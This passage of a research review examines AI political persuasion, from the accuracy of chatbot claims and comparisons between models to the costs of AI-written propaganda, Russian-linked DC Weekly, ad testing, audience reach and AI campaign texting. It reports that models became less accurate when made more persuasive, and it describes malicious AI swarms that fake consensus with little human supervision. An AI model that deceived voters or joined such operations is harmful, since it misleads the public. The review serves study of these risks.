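In the 2025 conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, meaning they scored above 50 for accuracy. But changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For instance, prompting the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% with other prompts to 62%.

In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. People in those conversations read roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, while people in an average conversation read roughly 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one.

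The false claims do not seem to have made these conversations more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conditions with the same total number of claims and found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims persuaded people more. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information did not increase persuasion either, but this was a weak test of lying because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

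Accuracy does not seem to help much either. In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If people can't spot false claims during a conversation, they won't penalize a persuader for making them. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy the models.

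### When asking for facts doesn't help

A campaign can't control claim density directly, but it can ask a model for facts and evidence. This was the most persuasive of the eight prompts tested in 2025, but it works better with some models than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same prompt to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how much they raised the share of people who took their side, in percentage points.

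| Model | Simple instruction to persuade | Prompt to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The prompt made no overall difference. It came with small gains for Claude and Grok, some of which could easily be chance, but it cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half. That drop is surprising because the prompt had worked especially well with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

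Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more explicit sources, evidence and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinion change was most strongly associated with calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a state representative. GPT-5 used these unusually often when it had only the simple instruction. It is unclear whether the calls to action caused the change, because a chatbot may suggest an action only once the other person has started to agree.

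These results are stronger evidence against the prompt than against claim density, because the ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims the chatbot made. If newer models already make many claims without being told to, asking them for facts may add few that matter. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not why GPT-5 became so much worse.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

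Facts about an issue seem to be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies compared, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

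The researchers found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing. The estimated correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the other. With so few versions, a true correlation of 0.5 is compatible with both results, so opinions and actions may be more closely related than estimated.

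The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from existing supporters. These supporters may have needed a reason to act now more than another fact about the issue. A campaign trying to get its own voters to the polls may therefore gain less from packing more claims into a conversation than one trying to win over opponents.

Facts about what an action achieves may work better. In the last study of the contest with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and the professional canvassers each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations accomplish. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers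 by 7. This study did not include a slowed-down AI, so it can't show how much of the 14.7-point lead came from writing more.

### How long the advantage lasts and where it applies

AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 by the follow-up survey five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had registered their plans for the main studies in advance, but not their plan for this follow-up.

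There was no sign that opinions formed under a barrage of claims fade faster than others. They might have, because people have had less chance to think them through. The effect of AI persuasion fell to 14% of its original size and that of human persuasion to 5%, but both figures are imprecise.

A high output rate can thus make AI more persuasive within a conversation as well as increase the volume of text it produces, at least in written conversations long enough to hold dozens of claims. The contest may have exaggerated AI's advantage because its rules barred human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared facts might do better. The advantage may also be smaller in spoken conversation, where neither side can deliver 294 words in a second, and a campaign text message has no room for 37 claims. Even in a chat window,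 people may stop reading if they aren't paid to continue.

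## Cheap production of political messages

A model that can write 294 words in a second can also write to a million people for very little money. On this fact rests the argument that volume matters more than potency, which has four premises:

1. AI cuts the cost of producing a message.
2. Lower costs lead persuaders to produce more messages.
3. The quality of the messages does not fall.
4. More messages mean more influence.

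The first three premises could all be true without the fourth, which depends on how many people see the messages.

### From troll farms to swarms

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) made an influential early version of the argument in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, drawing on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, make campaigns larger and help firms that sell propaganda. They gave the example of a medical student who in 2019 used GPT-2 to write comments in the voice of ordinary citizens and sent them to the state of Idaho about its health insurance plans. Volunteers could not tell these comments from human ones.

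Goldstein and colleagues also expected AI to write more persuasively than propagandists who know little about their target's language or culture. They expected campaigns to become harder to detect as well, because AI words every message differently and platforms had caught many earlier operations by looking for identical text.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas.

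An AI swarm would mainly produce the appearance of agreement. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand apparently independent voices might sway someone whom none of them could persuade alone. The effect of volume could therefore exceed the sum of the individual messages' effects. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and say that platform design and people's growing distrust of unverified content could reduce them.

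Swarms have also become more technically plausible. The newsletter writer endhitz reports in *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo* that a University of Southern California study confirmed that AI agents can coordinate propaganda without human direction. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as a plausible near-future escalation whose full capabilities are still emerging.

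### What a message and a conversation cost

Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it appeared in September 2026. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026). OpenAI has since released newer versions of Astra and Sol.

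A 200-word message takes about 267 tokens of output and perhaps 300 tokens of instructions. A ten-turn conversation costs far more than ten separate messages, because the model has to process everything said so far before each reply. If the model writes 300 words per turn and the other person writes 30, the model produces 4,000 tokens over ten turns but processes 23,200 tokens of input.

| Writer | 200-word message | Ten-turn conversation |
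|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 cents | 43 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.3 cents | 9 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Paid human | $3.75 to $6 | $0.33 to $2.22 |

These are simple estimates. If Astra spends 1,000 tokens on hidden reasoning before it writes, the message costs about 7 cents. But discounts for text the model has already processed could bring the cost of Astra's conversation below 30 cents. For some models, including Luna, customers who can wait up to eight hours for their text pay 40% less, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

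*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ten human-written articles a day would cost $4,500 a month, while Google's Gemini could write them for 30 cents. The human estimate is based on a Chinese writing service that charges about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words.

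In the table, the price of a conversation held by a person is based on wages at Russian propaganda operations and an assumed 14 minutes of work, the median length of a conversation in the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers. Press reports collected in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) put those wages between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour.

Even an expensive AI model therefore produces messages hundreds of times more cheaply than paid writers. The saving on conversations is much smaller. Astra costs more than the worst-paid Russian operator, though it writes several times as much in each reply. A persuader who wants to hold millions of conversations has a strong reason to use a smaller model.

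Prices have fallen much less for the best models than for the cheapest. GPT-4's output cost $60 per million tokens in 2023. Output from Astra, one of the best current models, costs $50, while output from Luna, at the bottom of the range, costs less than 1% of what GPT-4's did.

A swarm would be cheap at any of these prices. Suppose 1,000 personas each write ten 30-word posts a day and read 1,000 tokens of discussion and stored memories before each one. A month of this would cost about $3,600 with Astra, $720 with Sol or $36 with Luna, mostly for reading. Musser estimated that a post by a Russian operator costs 44 cents on average, so the same 300,000 posts would cost $132,000 in wages.

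### The cost of checking

Those figures assume that nobody checks what the model writes. Musser thought that most campaigns would have a person approve each post, in which case

cost per usable post = (cost of checking one draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Suppose a post costs 44 cents in wages to write, and a worker can check a draft five times as fast, for 8.8 cents. If the model costs 1 cent per draft and half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 20 cents, a saving of 55%. A free model would raise the saving only to 60%, because the worker's wages make up nearly all the cost. Averaging over a wide range of checking speeds, Musser found that AI saves money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable, and that a highly reliable model could save up to 70%.

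Cheaper tokens therefore make little difference to a campaign that checks every message. A campaign saves far more by not checking, either because models have become reliable enough or because it cares little about mistakes.

Writing is also only part of a campaign's costs, and Musser pointed out that running fake accounts and finding distribution channels may cost more. If writing takes up 20% of the budget, making it free lets the campaign grow by only a quarter for the same money. Cheaper writing may therefore increase the number of messages by less than the price comparison suggests.

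### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost unchanged from other outlets, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

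The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original and the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. According to one note, the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government". Other notes contained importance scores for news stories, which suggests that AI also helped choose what to publish.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day. This estimate is conservative because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier period before the slump as their baseline.

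The range of topics grew too. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each article's mix of 28 topics, and measured how evenly the article was spread across them. This measure rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Articles also mentioned guns and crime more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The site no longer needed sources that already had the slant it wanted, because it could use AI to slant neutral stories from mainstream outlets.

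These results support the claim that AI increases output, but lower writing costs can't be the whole reason. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so AI did not replace expensive writers here. It may have saved time on selection and translation, or the operators may have expanded for other reasons and adopted AI as part of the expansion. The Hamas attack of 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, also gave every news site more to publish. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other changes inside the operation. Wack also told Dolan that the results do not apply to campaigns in other contexts (*Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, 2025).

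Most of the additional articles were probably meant to make the site look like a real newspaper, not to persuade anybody. The aim was for readers to trust the dozen or more carefully made false stories planted among them. The best known claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it.

### Counting AI-written posts

Evidence from one site is a poor guide to how much AI has increased the volume of text elsewhere. Williams and colleagues cite a study that found the number of AI-written articles rose by 57% on mainstream news sites and 474% on disinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023, though both increases may have started from very low numbers. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes AI-generated content as prevalent across most social media platforms. That content includes images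 and video as well as text, and much of it is made to earn money rather than to persuade.

Estimating the AI-written share of posts requires a detector, and detectors make two kinds of mistake:

measured share = true share × share of AI posts caught + human share × share of human posts wrongly flagged

When AI writes only a small share of posts, a detector's estimate of that share is almost meaningless without the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI writes 10% of posts, the detector will flag 12.5% of all posts. If AI writes none, it will still flag 5%. Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, but the rates change with each new model, and short posts contain little text for a detector to analyze.

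People also can't count AI-written messages by reading them, because they often mistake AI text for human writing. Williams and colleagues showed 2,340 people human and AI-written material for an imaginary British disinformation campaign, including news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies. Participants judged text from Llama 3, a freely available model from 2024, to be human-written 62% of the time. On average, they judged the real human writing to be human-written less often than that.

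### Whether quality holds up

Wack and colleagues also tested how persuasive DC Weekly's articles were, using ten about the war in Ukraine from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. Each of 880 Americans read an article, said how far they agreed with its main point and rated the site's credibility. Readers of both sets agreed substantially more than people who had not read the articles. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

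Credibility differed by only 1.2 points on a scale converted to 0–100. The reported P-value implies that the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 5 points in either direction. Human writers at established outlets wrote the earlier articles, so GPT-3, a weak model by current standards, roughly matched human partisan journalism in credibility. However, it worked from the facts and quotations in those articles, which is easier than inventing a story.

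Other tests with early models had similar results. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, the source of the survey method, found that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as those from real covert campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which researchers sent American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails as often as the students' or slightly less often, depending on the topic. Current models can be more persuasive than professional canvassers, so there is little reason to think that a campaign must accept weaker messages if it uses AI.

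Actual campaigns often publish worse content. According to endhitz, the research firm Graphika found that most of the content from Russian and Chinese state campaigns was "AI slop", including fake news sites that left prompts for the model in their headlines. Propagandists can use the savings from AI to produce better messages or more of them, and many seem to choose more. Using AI need not lower the quality of messages, but in practice it may.

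### Making many versions and keeping the best

Cheap production can also make messages more persuasive. A campaign that can afford to produce 20 messages instead of one can test them all and send everyone the most persuasive.

Hewitt and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much campaigns could gain from such testing. They analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaign organizations, all Democratic or left-leaning, tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 participants in 2018 and 2020. The experiments ran on a commercial testing platform, and the researchers included every one that met their criteria, so campaigns could not hide their failures.

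| Election | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Across elections and outcomes, the standard deviation of ads' effects was about half the average effect, so ads 50% better than average are quite common. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as tone, emotion, the speaker and the use of facts predicted an ad's success, and almost none did so consistently from one election to the next. Because the better ads are hard to identify reliably beforehand, it is worth producing many versions and testing them.

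The researchers simulated how many votes ad testing would add for a Senate campaign that otherwise gains one vote for every $200 of advertising. With a budget of $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to an expected 5,000, or 32%. With $5 million, it added 15,197 to an expected 25,000, or 61%. At both budgets, the campaign gained the most votes by spending more than a tenth of its money on tests. The researchers assumed that ads which do better in a survey do better on television by the same proportion, which nobody has properly checked.

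Testing more AI-written versions of a message helps a campaign, but the gain levels off long before the number of versions reaches the thousands. Suppose the average message moves people by 2 points, the true effects of different versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the campaign can test on 10,000 people in total. Suppose also that people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for their earlier views. The table shows how many points the winning version would add, on average, to the effect of a typical message.

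| Versions | Gain if tests were perfect | Gain with 10,000 test subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Testing more messages brings diminishing returns even when the tests are perfectly accurate, because exceptionally good messages are rare and each further improvement takes many more attempts. As with targeting, real tests also become noisier when a campaign divides the same number of people among more versions. If it tests 1,000 versions on 10,000 people, only ten people see each one.

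Writing 1,000 versions with Astra would cost $16. Testing each on 500 people, at the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assume, would cost $1.25 million. AI has reduced the cost of writing, which was already cheaper than testing. Video ads currently cost more to produce than to test. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of producing one at $15,000, so ten ads would cost $150,000 to make and $25,000 to test on 1,000 people each. If AI can make good video ads for a few dollars, small campaigns will be able to test far more of them.

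The gain could be smaller for two other reasons. First, the ads in the archive came from dozens of organizations with different ideas, while one model's versions of a message may closely resemble each other, as they did when GPT-4 made much the same case to everyone in different words. If the messages' true effects vary less, choosing the best one helps less. Second, the message that tests best in June may not be the best one for October.

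A swarm could test messages by watching how real users react, without paying test subjects. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms might run millions of small tests this way and immediately spread the messages that do best. But likes and replies measure attention rather than persuasion, and a message may attract many replies because it annoys people.

Different versions may be useful even without testing. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting identical text from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers whether AI could make the repetition more effective by rewording the claim each time.

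### Who gains most from lower costs

Small actors gain the most relative to what they could do before. A government that already employs hundreds of writers saves on wages, but one person with a laptop can now produce as much text as those writers did. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), which is generally sceptical about AI's influence on opinion, also expects some of the largest effects among actors with little capacity. Commercial propagandists benefit too. An investigator at the firm Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that lower entry costs allow many more firms to offer such services.

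*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* warns that states have another advantage, because governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the models themselves. But Musser found that even a state running many large operations a year would be unlikely to save money on ordinary propaganda by training its own model, since existing models are good enough.

A large budget is a bigger advantage in testing ads than in writing them. A test costs the same whether the winning ad reaches 10,000 people or 10 million, so the simulated $5 million campaign gained nearly ten times as many votes from testing as the $1 million one. AI may therefore let small campaigns write as well as large ones, while large campaigns still gain more from using it.

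The benefit of AI also depends on the language. Foreign operators who write in English gain a great deal, because models write English well and remove the awkward phrasing that used to expose them. Goldstein and colleagues expected models to work best in languages with plenty of training data, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests that gaps in such data may limit fully autonomous operations in Africa. Where a language has few skilled writers, AI could in principle replace their scarce labour. But if only one draft in five is usable, AI saves labour only when a reviewer can check drafts more than five times as fast as they could write them, and that reviewer still has to know the language. Local detail can cause problems even in English. In the British experiments, most models were least convincing when they wrote about voting arrangements in particular parts of London.

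## From messages produced to people reached

Producing more messages adds to a campaign's influence only if people see them. Ben Tappin, who led the 2023 experiment on choosing ads by algorithm, thinks studies of online persuasion focus too much on how persuasive content is and neglect how many people see it. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, he argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

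### Ordinary messages with huge audiences

A post's total effect is its persuasiveness multiplied by the number of people it reaches, so a typical post that reaches 100 times as many people has 100 times the effect. Experiments suggest that persuasiveness varies little. In the archive of 617 campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, an ad two standard deviations above the average was only about twice as effective as the average ad. When Chen and colleagues compared seven AI models, the most persuasive combination of model and prompt also had about twice the effect of the least persuasive one. Reach varies far more, because some accounts have millions of followers and others have none, and platforms show popular posts to still more people.

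But this holds best when the messages are of the same kind. The average presidential ad in 2020 moved vote choice by 0.8 points, while AI conversations in the contest with expert persuaders moved opinions on policies by 12.9 points, about 16 times as much. These outcomes aren't equivalent, because many people have firmer views on presidential candidates than on policies. Still, an effect that much larger could make up for reaching far fewer people.

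Who sees a message also matters. A popular post may circulate mainly among people who already agree with it, while a story with few readers may reach a legislator. Members of the US Congress repeated one of DC Weekly's false stories, so the site's own traffic would understate how many people heard it.

More exposure can even reduce support among some people. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people with a favourable view of scientific authority found the messages easier to understand and became more supportive of climate policies. Those with an unfavourable view found them increasingly tiring and became less supportive. A campaign that measured success only by views would have missed this difference.

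### Why the number of posts is a poor measure

If a campaign publishes 1,000 posts, of which 990 get 20 views each and ten get 50,000 each, those ten account for 96% of the roughly 520,000 views. Publishing only half of the unsuccessful posts would cut the number of posts by almost half but the number of views by only about 2%. Researchers estimating a campaign's influence should therefore count views, or preferably the different people who saw the posts, rather than posts.

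Volume may still help, because the campaign can't know beforehand which posts will succeed, and extra posts cost little to produce. If every post has a 1% chance of becoming popular, publishing 10,000 posts instead of 1,000 should produce about 100 popular posts instead of ten.

People have only so much time to read. Suppose a social media feed shows each person 100 posts a day, chosen at random from 1,000, and a campaign wrote ten of the 1,000. On average, one of its posts will appear. If the campaign writes 100 posts while everybody else writes as many as before, about nine will appear. But if everybody else also writes ten times as much, the campaign is back to one. Being the first to produce more text can therefore bring an advantage, but only until competitors do the same.

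Real platforms favour posts they expect people to react to, and they remove some automated accounts. Both practices reduce the value of publishing thousands of dull posts, though the first may help a persuader who can make posts more engaging.

### Attention as the bottleneck

*Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI and elections by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, describes the widespread fear that AI will make it easier to create and target misinformation and propaganda. It cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion.

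Sceptics reply that making misleading content cheaper to produce should change little, because a shortage of it was not what held propagandists back. Such content was cheap to make long before language models existed, and most of it already went unnoticed. There is also little sign that people look for false stories and fail to find them. Someone who wants to believe that an election was stolen needs material that fits the general narrative, and people have always managed to supply it.

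In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez apply similar reasoning to AI in general. They expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news, however much AI produces, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve on a large scale. They think AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them.

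This argument is strongest for text that simply sits on a website or an obscure account, and weaker for content that AI helps to distribute. Weedon and colleagues point out that opportunities for distribution have also grown, and that much AI-generated content is designed to grab attention, rank high in search results or exploit whatever the algorithms currently promote.

A persuader can also reach other people's audiences by replying to their posts. A new account with no followers can reply to a post that a million people will see, and a thousand such accounts can fill the replies. If they also created a false appearance of agreement, as Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to do, higher volume would make the messages more persuasive as well as more widely seen.

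How much this matters is still unknown. Chen and colleagues think that flooding social media could have effects similar to those of conversations, possibly on a much larger scale, but they tested only conversations. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same post with different numbers of AI-written replies, then measuring their own opinions and their estimates of what others think.

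### Attention that chatbots already have

People come to chatbots with questions, so chatbots don't have to attract an audience. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), text from language models regularly reaches billions of people through chatbots and search engines. In the week before Britain's 2024 election, 13% of eligible voters, more than six million people, used chatbots to find information about it.

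This is a serious objection to the bottleneck argument, but it applies mainly to whoever controls the chatbot. A campaign can't simply take over the conversations people have with ChatGPT, but a company that owns a popular model could tilt its answers, as could a government with power over that company or an intruder who gained access. Kalla's field experiment, in which eight weeks of quiet persuasion barely moved opinions, suggests that doing this secretly might have little effect per person. Across hundreds of millions of users, though, even a tiny average effect could add up.

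Outsiders may be able to influence chatbots' answers indirectly, since models are trained on published text and search the web. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic argument than of the Democrats'. Models were more likely to reproduce a party's argument coherently when the party had framed the issue consistently across campaign material, official records and news coverage.

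Text that almost no human reads could therefore reach people through a chatbot's answers. Volume alone might not be enough, because a party would need to publish consistently and in sources that models draw on. The study examined chatbots' answers and didn't measure how many voters asked about the economy or whether the answers influenced them.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Campaigns that want to use their own chatbots have to get people to talk to them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included the cost of doing so. This earlier study, by some of the researchers who compared the seven models, followed the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it.

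The researchers measured acceptance in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. Both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment covered three issues and used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the ads, and slightly worse on one of the two measures.

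To include the first step, the researchers in effect calculated

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect per person reached

For video ads, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view, which campaign professionals reported from the 2024 election. They assumed that an ad in real life has only 1% of the lasting effect it has in a survey, or 0.05 percentage points. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded person.

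For chatbots, they spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for the model. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, that comes to $74 per persuaded person. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the figure to $53. On Prolific, a paid survey website, it was $48.

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the cost range in the published version of the study as $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods. All these figures concern support for policies, although the researchers also describe them as costs per vote.

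The AI model accounted for just over 1% of the cost of a conversation with an unpaid participant recruited through Meta. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded person would have fallen from $74 to $73. Cheaper AI therefore saves very little for a campaign that has to advertise to find people to talk to.

### Checking the comparison with ads

The chatbot estimates are based on few conversations. The unpaid Meta campaign had only 55, so allowing for chance alone, its true cost could easily be anywhere from about $55 to $100 per persuaded person. The estimates also generously count a single message as a conversation. Counting only people who wrote at least two messages raises the cost of the paid Meta campaign from $53 to $73 per persuaded person.

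A much bigger problem is that the researchers discounted the ads' effect by 99% but didn't discount the chatbots' effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where viewers can't skip some ads but don't have to pay attention to them. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used the lowest. The table shows how the results change with other assumptions.

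| Method | Share of survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Video ads | 1% | $100 |
| Video ads | 14% | $7 |
| Video ads | 60% | $2 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | 50% | $147 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | 100% | $48 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | 50% | $96 |

At the experts' median estimate, ads are about seven to ten times cheaper than chatbots, even if chatbots work as well outside surveys as in them. According to Google's data, the ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, ads would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded person even with the 1% assumption.

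Persuasion estimates probably need a smaller discount for chatbots than for ads, because someone who keeps replying must be paying some attention. But they still need one, because the researchers compared transcripts and found signs that Prolific users were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people they had recruited on Meta.

Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support on immigration by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad tested in the earlier study. If chatbots' lasting effects are larger by the same proportions, the $74 falls to somewhere between $32 and $49, which is still several times the $7 for ads.

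The study also concluded that ads are easier to scale, but its numbers only partly support this. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would persuade 21,000 of them under the 1% assumption. Showing the paid chatbot invitation to 130 million American adults would persuade an estimated 57,000. Under that assumption, the two methods persuade almost the same share of the people shown the ad or the invitation. With the experts' median, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 people, far more than the chatbot.

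Prolific, the cheapest source of conversations, had only around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. The estimate for Meta may also be too high, since people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organizations, and the most willing people would probably respond first.

### AI campaign texts in 2026

Campaigns don't need to advertise to reach voters by text, because they already have voters' phone numbers. CBS News reported that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used chatbots to text voters before the November midterms. Such systems work from campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day, and record what voters care about. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026),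 a human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

One of the largest known efforts took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that this took less than three weeks.

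Vector Political, another company that sells AI texting, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The table compares these efforts with the paid invitation on Meta.

| Effort | Contacts | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
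| Meta invitation with $1 payment | 8,253 people | 102 | 1.2% |

All three rates are close to 1%, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Vector Political also said that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts, which seems to contradict its own totals. This could be because the company texts the same people several times or doesn't count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation.

Vector Political says that only 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, though some talk to the chatbot for hours. That would mean between 2,000 and 6,000 of its 20,000 to 30,000 conversations were long, or at most about one for every 400 texts sent.

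These figures come from companies and groups with an interest in making the technology look successful, and do not show whether anyone's opinion changed. They do show that AI can hold many conversations at once. Ten thousand conversations in three weeks would occupy a large team of volunteers, who might also take longer to answer than the 30 seconds Convos promises. But the reply rate suggests that the main limit in Wisconsin was voters' interest rather than the supply of people to talk to them.

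### How people react to AI outreach

Low reply rates might mean that people dislike talking to a machine, or that they dislike campaign texts in general. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) separated these possibilities in an experiment with 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether a human or a chatbot would contact people.

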